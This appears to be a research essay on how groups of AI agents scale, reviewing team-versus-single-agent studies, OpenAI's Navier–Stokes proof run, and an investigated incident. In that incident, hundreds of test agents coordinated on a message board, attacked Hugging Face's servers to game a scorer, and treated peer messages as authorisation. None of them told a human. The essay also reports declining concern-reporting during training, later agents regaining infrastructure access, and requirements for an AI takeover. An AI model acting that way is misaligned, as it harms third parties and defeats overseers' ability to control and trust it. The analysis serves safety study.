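*Agensh* allows a rough check with the same model. Its agents tried to rebuild pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. After half an hour, the version built by a group of 128 agents passed 30 per cent of the tests. A single agent took between two and six hours to reach the same share. If the group needed the full half hour, its speed-up was between 4 and 12, which puts λ between about 0.3 and 0.5.

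Some groups are slower than a single agent. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, attribute this to two kinds of extra work that a single agent avoids. Each worker has to rediscover what the lead agent already knows, and someone has to reconcile conflicting results. The SquidAgent system, which takes this extra work into account, finished 2.6 times faster on average than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

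### Whether groups do better work or just make more attempts

Anthropic's tests suggest that adding agents mainly makes work faster. According to Understanding AI, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the report Anthropic published with the model) shows that results improved most between one agent and 10, and much less after that. With two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, attributed less than a tenth of the company's 10,000-agent mathematics result to the use of many agents.

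Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley found evidence to the contrary in a paper released on 17 September 2026. Understanding AI reports that their teams of agents scored higher than individual agents on some benchmarks, even when the individuals had plenty of time and computing power. On one task, only the team finished. The teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way. This is the most direct evidence that a group can do something a single agent cannot, but it is very limited because it comes from one task.

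A team may also succeed simply because it makes more attempts. To find out whether teamwork adds anything, researchers have to compare a team with the same number of agents working separately. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison on 12 tasks, including writing fast programs for AI chips, finding ways to attack a browser and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. An automatic scorer graded every attempt, and only the best one counted. Each agent ran Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, for 12 hours.

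Wang and colleagues compared several ways of using 100 agents. Ten teams of ten, each with a forum where members shared notes, beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their scores were 27 per cent higher on average. On the proof task, the best separate agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. But on the four tasks where the researchers also ran large teams, one team of 100 scored lower than one of 64. Ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent on these four tasks, and on two of them the best of 100 separate agents also beat it.

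A simple statistical model explains most of this. If attempts have an average score of μ and a standard deviation of σ, which measures how much they vary, the best of N attempts should score about

μ + σ × a_N,

where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.5 for 10 attempts and 2.5 for 100, and for large N it grows roughly as √(2 ln N). On a task that involved classifying the points of a network, separate agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. In the experiment, ten teams beat 100 agents by 17 per cent, somewhat more than the model predicts. A single team of 100 gets only one attempt, so it has to rely on its average. Earlier research that the paper cites also found that large groups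 tend to settle on one approach and lose the variety that a search needs.

Small teams can partly make up for a weaker model. At equal dollar cost, teams of Qwen agents beat five GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of the eight tasks that allowed a comparison. This would matter to an agent outside its developer's control that could get only open-weight models. But keeping the best of many results requires a way to tell which is best, which the scorer provided in these tasks.

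### Equal budgets and equal deadlines

Whether a group of agents beats a single agent often depends on whether researchers give both the same deadline or the same total labour. With the same deadline, a group of n agents makes n^λ times as much progress as a single agent. With the same total labour, each agent in the group works for only 1/n of the time, so the group makes n^(λ−1) times as much progress. When λ is between 0 and 1, the group therefore does better than the single agent on an equal deadline but worse on equal total labour. For example, if λ is 0.6, 100 agents make about 16 times as much progress as one agent when both have six hours, but only 16 per cent as much when both use the same total labour.

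*Agensh* gave every group of agents the same six-hour deadline on the five hardest tasks in ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing software without seeing its code. The average share of tests passed rose with the number of agents. The result on pandoc, the only task on which the researchers ran 1,024 agents, also rose.

| Agents | Average of five tasks | Pandoc |
|---|---|---|
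| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 26.5% | – |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1% |

The largest group had about a thousand times as much agent-time as the single agent, so we cannot tell from these results whether running it was a good use of computing power. The agents organised themselves as the groups grew. In the group of 128, they chose reviewers with relevant experience, and in the group of 1,024, several specialised in merging other agents' code.

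*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Every configuration had the same prompts, tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a group with a central coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. On planning tasks in a game, where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of group did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Groups whose members worked independently multiplied errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold when a coordinator checked results before combining them.

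*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026, journal version) found that extra agents tended to make results worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time, because coordination still used tokens and there was less room for improvement. The threshold is only a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explains about 37 per cent of the variation in results. If it holds, better models would have less need for extra agents on today's tasks, and the case for large groups would depend on tasks still too hard for one agent.

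A Stanford study of reasoning problems also found that a single agent almost always matched or beat five kinds of team given the same amount of compute, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. The study tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now old. The researchers acknowledge that a single agent has the advantage only while it can handle everything in its context, and models often struggle with long contexts.

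*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) seems to contradict this, but it compares groups of agents with voting, where one model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is used. At an equal budget, agents that debated one another scored 1.3 percentage points higher than voting, and agents that combined one another's answers scored 2.7 points higher. These results show that exchanging ideas can beat voting, but not that it can beat one agent that thinks for longer.

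A group can outperform a single agent on an equal budget if the single agent stops making progress. On the network task, Wang and colleagues found that an agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after 6 hours to 52.7 after 12. Two agents working for 6 hours use the same budget as one working for 12, and they raised the average by 5.4 points. The formula for an equal budget assumes that a single agent's progress keeps pace with its hours, so it underestimates groups on jobs where one agent gets stuck.

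*Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent, at equal cost and at equal time, on speeding up software that ran on Macs. For $200, the team made the software 5.6 per cent faster and the single agent made it 4.7 per cent faster. The team took 8 hours to spend that much, and the single agent took 20. By 20 hours, the team had spent $509 and made the software 8.3 per cent faster. The team's lead at equal cost was larger on a program for an AMD chip, where $300 produced a 2.13-fold speed-up from the team and a 1.65-fold speed-up from the single agent.

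In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams outscored single agents on ProgramBench but cost more and took longer. The gains were largest on the easier tasks. When workers ran in the background, the lead agent often acted on partial results or ended the job before the workers had finished.

Some of the apparent benefit of adding agents may come from extra checking. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (2026) compared an agent that could launch helpers with one that worked alone, at equal time and cost. Scores depended more on how often agents checked their program against the original than on how many agents took part, and a single agent could do the same checks.

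Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the best group size by counting tokens. They had groups of 1 to 32 Kimi K2 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. Tokens per agent fell up to about eight agents and then rose, so they call eight the most efficient size. But total tokens rose with every increase in group size, so a single agent used the fewest tokens per application. Tokens per agent may have fallen at first only because more agents shared the same work. The comparison of group sizes did not cover quality or speed, so it does not show whether eight agents are better than one.

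### Coordination time in Avalon-M1

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time agents spend coordinating. A "CEO" agent could hire up to eight specialists, all copies of the model Avalon-M1-Mini. The agents shared files and a message board, and each could read the others' complete record of work. Time counted as coordination when an agent used a tool to deal with other agents or with the organisation they shared. On long jobs, coordination took up 12 per cent of working time with one specialist and 30 per cent with eight.

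That increase would have been much larger if every agent had kept in touch with every other. At 12 per cent for a single link, nine agents would have spent 96 per cent of their time on coordination. The actual pattern was close to a reporting tree. Even so, many teams probably coordinated too much. Among the largest teams, those that spent 15 to 20 per cent of their time on coordination scored best, while those that spent far more or far less scored below average.

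Coordination time accounts for only part of the loss from working side by side. Two agents that spend 12 per cent of their time coordinating have the equivalent of 1.76 agents left for the job, and nine agents at 30 per cent have 6.3. Multiplying the number of agents by 4.5 therefore multiplies productive time by 3.6, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.85. If the true λ for such groups is closer to Ord's 0.5 to 0.7, agents lose the rest in other ways, such as duplicating work or waiting for one another.

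Zarov and colleagues also counted lines of code, which grew as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists. Eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended jobs, which leave room for different approaches, and 0.31 on jobs with a fixed specification. These exponents are a poor substitute for λ because more code is not necessarily better. They also understate growth because N excludes the CEO. Zarov and colleagues point out that even output exactly proportional to the total number of agents would give an exponent of about 0.73.

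### Training agents to work together

A model trained only to work alone may work badly with other agents. Brown said on a podcast that messages from other agents used to distract reasoning models. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools to exchange messages and encourages them to reach goals together. Brown called this "a very difficult thing to train".

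Avalon-M1 is a more open example because its developers published their method. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Every agent received the same reward, based on the whole group's results, and a time limit encouraged them to work in parallel. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent.

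The agents also learned to organise themselves differently. On software projects, lead engineers rose from about 1 per cent of hires to 11 per cent. These leads wrote much of the program themselves rather than spending their time managing, while others tested and reviewed it. The share of groups in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent.

The researchers compared groups of agents with single agents on 16 benchmarks. Allowing up to eight hires raised Avalon-M1-Mini's score by an average of 3.6 percentage points. It lowered the score of Nemotron 3 Super, which has the same base model but no training in this kind of teamwork, by 2.7 points, and that of another model, Inkling Small, by 5.2 points. Training can therefore make teamwork improve a model's results instead of worsening them, though the other two models may have done worse because they were unfamiliar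 with the software that connected the agents.

Most of this gain came from extra computing power. When the researchers made a single agent write as many tokens as the group, it recovered about four fifths of the advantage. Eight agents working separately, with another copy choosing the best answer, scored within a point of the group on average. The group's main advantage was speed, since it took about a third as long as the single agent with the same number of tokens. If all nine agents took part, this threefold speedup means that λ was 0.5, at the bottom of Ord's range. But the group wrote no more tokens than the single agent, so much of the extra agent-time must have been waiting, which uses little computing power.

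Results also varied widely by task. On a test of difficult mathematical proofs, scores rose from 23.8 per cent for a single agent to 45.2 per cent with up to four hires, then fell to 39.0 per cent with eight. On two of the three coding benchmarks, the group with eight hires did worse than a single agent. In a betting simulation, the single agent lost about 4 per cent of its money and the eight-hire group lost 23 per cent.

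In one scenario, agents trained on a shared reward became less likely to report concerns as training continued. They could take control from a human committee or report concerns to an independent inspector. No agent took control at any stage of training. After 50 training steps, at least one agent reported a concern in every run, but from step 100 onwards this happened in at most 7 per cent of runs. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, though they did not test this.

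The agents did not become more cooperative in general, either. In the stag hunt game, each of eight players could hunt alone for a guaranteed reward or join a hunt that offered a larger reward but succeeded only if at least six players joined. The share of agents that chose the joint hunt fell from 98 to 56 per cent during training. Their reasoning suggests that they had become more cautious about relying on others, rather than more selfish. Copies that work well together on a shared task may therefore still fail to cooperate when doing so puts their own rewards at risk.

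### The case for fast-diminishing returns

In an October 2026 essay, Naam argues that adding agents is useful for speed but soon stops helping with harder problems. He distinguishes several kinds of diminishing returns. If output grows as the number of agents to the power of 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many agents, while with an exponent of 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. If returns are logarithmic, every tenfold increase in agents adds the same number of points to the score, and some curves flatten even faster. Naam thinks the best evidence from larger groups shows logarithmic or worse returns.

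The pandoc results support him. Each doubling of the group added about 2.4 percentage points between 1 agent and 128, but only 1.4 between 128 and 1,024. However, the remaining tests were probably harder, so a percentage point at the top of the scale may represent more progress than one at the bottom. The average over all five tasks rose less regularly. Each doubling added half a point up to 8 agents, nearly three points between 8 and 32, and about one point after that.

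Scores that grow logarithmically with the number of agents are also compatible with Ord's estimate, which describes the group's speed-up rather than its score. Suppose that each doubling of an agent's working time adds 3 points to its score (an invented figure) and that λ is 0.6. Doubling the number of agents is then equivalent to multiplying working time by 2^0.6, which adds 1.8 points. The score grows logarithmically with the number of agents, while the speed-up grows as n^0.6. Naam's curves therefore reflect both how hard it is to raise a score and how much agents lose by working together.

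Naam also points out that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold, so experiments grew roughly as token use to the power of 0.1. The comparison mixes several factors, though, because experiments need their own chips, agents spend tokens on many other jobs, and better-chosen experiments may be worth more than extra ones.

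He contrasts these results with models of an intelligence explosion, including Chan and colleagues' model, where λ is 1.4. With λ at 0.6, doubling the research workforce would multiply progress by 1.5 instead of 2.6. Whether AI progress would speed up depends on the ratio of λ to β, the difficulty of finding new ideas, so a low λ does not by itself show that progress would fail to speed up. Past rates of progress mainly determine the ratio, so a lower λ would normally come with a lower β.

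Naam's argument may not hold for agents trained in teamwork, because the curves describe agents with little such training. Training turned a loss into a gain for Avalon-M1, and Naam accepts that returns may change as methods improve. But training could improve a model's results at every group size without reducing the losses as groups grow. To show that training changes the shape of the curve, researchers would have to compare trained and untrained models at many group sizes, and the Avalon-M1 groups had at most nine agents. Brown, who has seen OpenAI's results from much larger groups, does not expect such groups to make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, though he has not ruled out a threefold improvement.

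### From a hundred agents to millions

If λ stayed constant, three million agents would finish a job about 1,700 times faster than one agent if λ is 0.5, and about 34,000 times faster if it is 0.7. A job that takes one agent a year would take them about five hours at the lower value and about 15 minutes at the higher. This twentyfold gap comes entirely from uncertainty in λ, which hardly matters for small groups. Ten agents would be about 3 times faster than one at the lower value and 5 times faster at the higher.

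Speed-ups that large are also implausible for most jobs, because some steps have to wait for others. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/s. Suppose s is 1 per cent and the rest of the job divides perfectly. A hundred agents would then be about 50 times faster than one, which suggests a λ of 0.85. With that exponent, the predicted speed-up for a million agents would be about 127,000, but the true figure would be just under 100. An experiment with 100 agents could easily miss the limit, even though almost all of the next 999,900 agents would be useless.

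Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research has a ceiling of this kind. The usual economic models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell objects that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

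In his model, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work at the same time. This technology includes simulators, which allow engineers to test many designs at once, and systems that coordinate agents. As it improves, more researchers can usefully work at once, and the effect of automating research depends on how fast this limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If it rises more slowly than that but still faster than technology as a whole, progress accelerates more gradually. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may increase the rate of progress without causing that rate to keep rising.

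Trammell expects a single sharp rise in the ceiling when AI agents replace people, because copies may be much easier to coordinate. Nobody has measured how high the new ceiling would be. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined research problem, such as making it cheaper to train a small language model, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Repeating this with better coordination software would show how quickly the ceiling can rise. The *Agensh* experiment on pandoc has a similar design, but it used 1,024 agents, so applying its result to three million would mean extrapolating nearly 3,000-fold.

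A workforce of millions can instead split into small teams. If it has 300,000 separate jobs, it can give each to a team of ten, and λ then matters only within each team. Looking for faults in a million different programs can be divided this way, unlike designing one aircraft. Putting all 300,000 teams on the same job would add much less. In the statistical model that Wang and colleagues use, going from ten teams to 300,000 only about triples the benefit of picking the best result.

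## What groups of hundreds and thousands of agents have done

The largest group in those experiments had 1,024 agents. In September 2026, OpenAI used about ten times as many on a single mathematical problem. Two months earlier, about 1,200 of its agents had organised themselves without anyone's permission. Neither case had a comparison group, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments of how results change with group size. They are more useful for seeing how agents divide work when there are too many for a person to direct.

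### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof by AI agents that a fluid that starts out smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time, when a smooth outside force acts on it. The proof concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians did not know whether a singularity could form under these equations, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

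People at OpenAI chose the agents' goal. On 1 September, they heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they set agents running a new, unreleased model to work on all the open ones. They divided the agents into groups whose members could exchange messages. For the Navier–Stokes problem, they told some groups to try to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth and others that it can break down.

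They also set some easier problems. One was a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out a fluid's motion. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the harder problems, so it moved agents from the others to work on it and gave them the Euler solution to build on.

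Agents within a group shared ideas directly. To pass ideas between groups, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such prompts. It had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents.

The business-school professor Ethan Mollick had expected that people would need to design organisations for agents, much as they do companies. He now thinks he was wrong, because OpenAI's staff did so little organising: they set up some groups, changed direction once and had Codex pass on the best ideas. But those few decisions affected thousands of agents at a time. Staff decided which problem should get most of the computing power, split that problem into versions and arranged for groups to learn from one another. The agents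 divided the work within each group, but OpenAI's account does not describe how.

Agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, or about 8.5 a second. If 10,000 agents ran throughout, each sent one about every 20 minutes. They also wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 48,000 for every message, so they probably spent most of their effort on their own parts of the problem. A group of 10,000 has about 50 million pairs, so if each message went to one agent, 2.7 million messages could have put at most about 5 per cent of the pairs in direct contact. A message that many agents read would have spread an idea much further.

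### How much the number of agents mattered

The 130 billion tokens amount to 260,000 days of work at Chan and colleagues' rate of 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, or about 48,000 days at the 2.7 million tokens implied by Epoch AI's estimate. Spread over 88 hours, that is equivalent to a workforce of between 13,000 and 71,000 people, which is larger than Los Alamos but far smaller than the biggest human employers. Both rates come from older models on other tasks, so they are only a rough guide to how much the agents did.

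The labour was also fairly cheap. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model. Navier–Stokes would account for $6.5 million of that. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars".

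A smaller group might have found the same proof more slowly. If Ord's parallelisation exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 held for this model and for such a large group, 1,000 agents would have needed 12 to 18 days, and a single agent would have needed one to six years. Brown goes further and credits most of the result to the model, estimating that the use of many agents accounts for less than a tenth of it.

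The Euler result supports Brown. Nearly 100 agents worked for 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours, which is less than 1 per cent of the 880,000 that 10,000 agents could work in 88 hours. They also settled a question that OpenAI was surprised to find within reach. But the Euler problem may have been much easier, and OpenAI's account does not include smaller groups' results on Navier–Stokes. Without that comparison, outsiders cannot check Brown's estimate.

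The run also shows the limits of adding labour. OpenAI reported no solutions to the other Millennium problems, although it moved agents off those problems early and so tried them less thoroughly.

### Checking the proof

After the agents finished, GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This check makes a hidden gap in the reasoning very unlikely, and OpenAI published the Lean version so that outsiders can run it themselves. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one the Clay Institute asked about, because Lean cannot check this.

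When OpenAI announced the result, TechSpot noted that outside mathematicians had not yet reviewed it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treated the problem as solved. Some weeks later, Mollick wrote that the proof had not been formally accepted, though the Clay Institute appeared to consider the matter settled. So the proof is probably correct, but it has not yet completed the usual mathematical review.

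It is less clear how much the agents depended on people's work. The rumour that prompted the run turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his spare time. They had solved closely related problems with the help of a language model. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that OpenAI's proof takes the same broad approach as theirs, one that Buckmaster said "almost nobody" was working on. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It also says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely.

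Even if no mathematical idea passed between the two efforts, the rumour suggested to OpenAI that current methods could solve problems of this kind, which made it more reasonable to spend millions of dollars on them. A group of agents choosing its own projects would not usually have such a hint.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a security test. Each agent had to use one particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden code, and each was supposed to work alone. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on what followed, no model had ever solved 198 of them.

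On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible discovered that it could leave messages in a system all the agents used, and posted a request for help there. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning as they worked. Two of the three work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

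Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were trying to pass the ExploitGym test and quickly worked out how it generated its hidden codes, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they had also read the paper that introduced the test, and they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They therefore looked for a way to fool the scorer on every task. This search led them to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records showing how the scorer worked.

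The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained the code, so they could have received full marks by submitting it. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get round a check that did not exist. This was a correlated failure on a large scale, and the message board probably made it worse, because every newcomer read the mistake there as an established fact.

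### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task arrived. It had a much larger computing budget, so the first agent sent it a file of findings and let it take over. The second agent wrote that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began to assign work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted one often passed parts of it on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

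No one had appointed it, and it did not control everything. When the attack on Hugging Face began, other agents took over as the main coordinators and assigned participants to separate "lanes". Of the messages on the board that the investigators could classify, just over half shared information or ideas, over a quarter asked for something, and only about one in twenty dealt with coordination.

The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or VETO to block a plan. In one case, an agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding after the file disappeared. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace it. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the agent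 that had restored it.

At other times the rules failed. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody answered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent complaining that another's messages were blocking its queue and that its requests to pause had been ignored. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing important messages cryptographically, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

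The board did allow the group to learn something that no agent could have discovered alone, however long it worked. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it never saw what the scorer did. One agent suggested that those about to submit could arrange for information about the scorer to reach the board after their runs ended. Many attempts failed, but one revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The obstacle came from the rules of the test rather than the difficulty of the problem, so this does not show that groups can solve harder problems than individuals.

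Such experiments could ruin an agent's own chance of passing, so the coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and press them to volunteer. One agent agreed, then tried to delay for two hours. It apparently went ahead after another agent told it that it had already lost its chance of a valid score and that the result could help hundreds of others. A human organisation can seldom ask this of its staff, but many of the volunteers thought they were giving up very little because they believed they had already failed. One described its own utility as "maybe already near zero" and sacrifice as "rational".

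### What they wrote about their reasons

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 participants that joined the attack in the hour with the most new arrivals. An agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or the division of work, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

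Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another agent that stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. After a peer posted GO with a six-minute deadline, the agent resumed, writing that "GO authorization" had arrived. It had treated the peer's message as permission, though the peer had no authority to give it.

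A few agents refused to take part. One wrote that the activity on the board was "clearly unethical. We won't." Another agent asked the group for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. A third vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. The agents that respected this limit continued to attack Hugging Face's computers. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined it.

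None of the agents told a human, although the investigators found between three and six that considered reporting what was happening. Some of these thought it was not their job, and others saw no way to contact anyone. Similarly, agents became less likely to report concerns to an inspector during Avalon-M1's training. We do not know that the agents in either case wanted to hide anything from people. But having this many agents gives little protection against wrongdoing if each one leaves it to another to report it.

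### When OpenAI's runs ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the agents' runs. Activity on the board had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers by then, but the models were still running on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI had given the agents budgets for the test, and they did not have to earn money or find anywhere else to run. They also did not have to recruit strangers. Nearly all the agents on the board were copies of one model, and most had been given the same kind of task. The incident therefore gives little evidence about whether a group could build a workforce from scratch or keep one after losing access to its developer's computers.

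The Navier–Stokes run leaves the same gap, since OpenAI supplied everything the agents needed. In both cases, the agents managed labour that somebody else had provided. They might have organised themselves much less successfully if they had needed to pay for each new worker, or to spend part of their effort hiding from the company that funded them.

Some of what the group built outlasted its members. Agents that found the board after 13 July adopted the practice of signing messages. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model regained access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI detected unusual activity that day and began shutting down the test. Ending a group's runs does not necessarily remove its work, and later agents can build on what remains.

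### A swarm, a tribe or many copies with the same idea

The agents sometimes called themselves a "swarm", and many news reports adopted the word. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"?*, the AI safety researcher David Scott Krueger compares such a group to a colony of bees, which divide up tasks without direction from the queen. He suggests it may be better to think of the group as a single mind.

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the Hugging Face agents behaved more like a human tribe than a swarm. In a swarm, each member reacts to its neighbours, as birds do in a flock. The agents had shared rules, made sacrifices for the group and kept practices going as members came and went. Morris considers this a much more powerful form of cooperation because knowledge can build up over time.

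A simpler explanation is that many copies of one model, given similar problems, produced the same idea. Cotra wrote a personal account of the investigation for her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and a reader commenting on the EA Forum repost suggested that each agent was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating with others helped. On this view, the agents did not need a common identity or loyalty to the group.

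The history of the board's mailboxes supports both Morris and the simpler explanation. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox where others could leave messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing about the first. Hours after that, a third agent deliberately copied an existing mailbox, and the practice spread. Copies of a model may therefore be unusually quick to invent the same thing, while a shared record lets them build on an invention instead of repeating it.

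Krueger's idea of a single mind fits the evidence least well, because the agents blocked one another's plans, ignored requests to wait and worried that others were impersonating them. Morris's comparison better explains the rules and how the agents passed on knowledge, but it probably exaggerates their loyalty. Only about a fifth of the agents in the motive analysis mentioned helping others, and the sacrifices often came from agents that thought they had nothing to lose. Nearly all the agents were interested in the scorer, as we would expect from copies pursuing the same goal.

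Morris also describes the behaviour as spontaneous, comparing it to human evolution on a much shorter timescale. The agents in July did organise without instructions, but OpenAI's account makes it doubtful that the behaviour was spontaneous. The company had trained the main model to persist at tasks and to collaborate with other agents through an official messaging tool, and it believes the model extended this habit to situations where it did not have the tool. Agents had already used the same system to leave notes for one another during training in May, and training rewarded some of this behaviour.

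The evidence for any of these readings has an unusual weakness because one of the two models involved helped to gather it. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could investigate, and there was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it and summarise what it found. They caught the model making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they warn that it may have made the group seem more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

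## Which catastrophic plans more labour would make possible

A workforce a thousand times larger than the group that attacked Hugging Face could attack many more companies, but it might get no closer to killing millions of people or overthrowing a government. States already command millions of workers, so a shortage of staff cannot be the only thing that prevents catastrophes. More labour makes a catastrophe more likely only if too few people had the skill or were willing to help.

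### What agents cannot speed up

Suppose that agents can do a share p of a plan, measured by the time it would take people, and that they do it s times faster. If the steps follow one another, the full form of Amdahl's law gives

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

If agents can do the work that takes up 80 per cent of a plan's time, and do it ten times as fast as people, the whole plan goes 3.6 times as fast. If they work a hundred times as fast, it goes 4.8 times as fast. Adding more agents can't raise the overall speedup above 5 times, because the other 20 per cent takes as long as before, so a five-year plan would still take at least a year.

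The part that agents can't speed up may be physical work, waiting, getting materials that somebody else controls, or finding an insight that nobody has had. Agents can hire people for some physical work, and more agents can search for the insight, though the experiments with up to 100 agents suggest that returns fall quickly. Agents can do very little about waiting, such as the time concrete takes to set. However, p can change during a plan. For example, a better design might need fewer physical tests, which would shorten the part that agents can't speed up.

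| Plan | Work that agents could do | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Large cyber campaign | Finding weaknesses, breaking in, sorting stolen data | Unrepaired flaws in systems that many people depend on |
| Mass-casualty weapon | Research, planning, design | Controlled materials, physical work, time for tests |
| Seizure of a state | Planning, surveillance, administration | Armed force, and officials and soldiers who obey or stand aside |
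| AI takeover | All of the above | Computers safe from shutdown, physical power, a shared goal |

### Cyber campaigns

Hacking comes closest to needing only labour, because attackers do nearly all of it on computers, often with free tools. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an early case in which agents appear to have replaced much of a team. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

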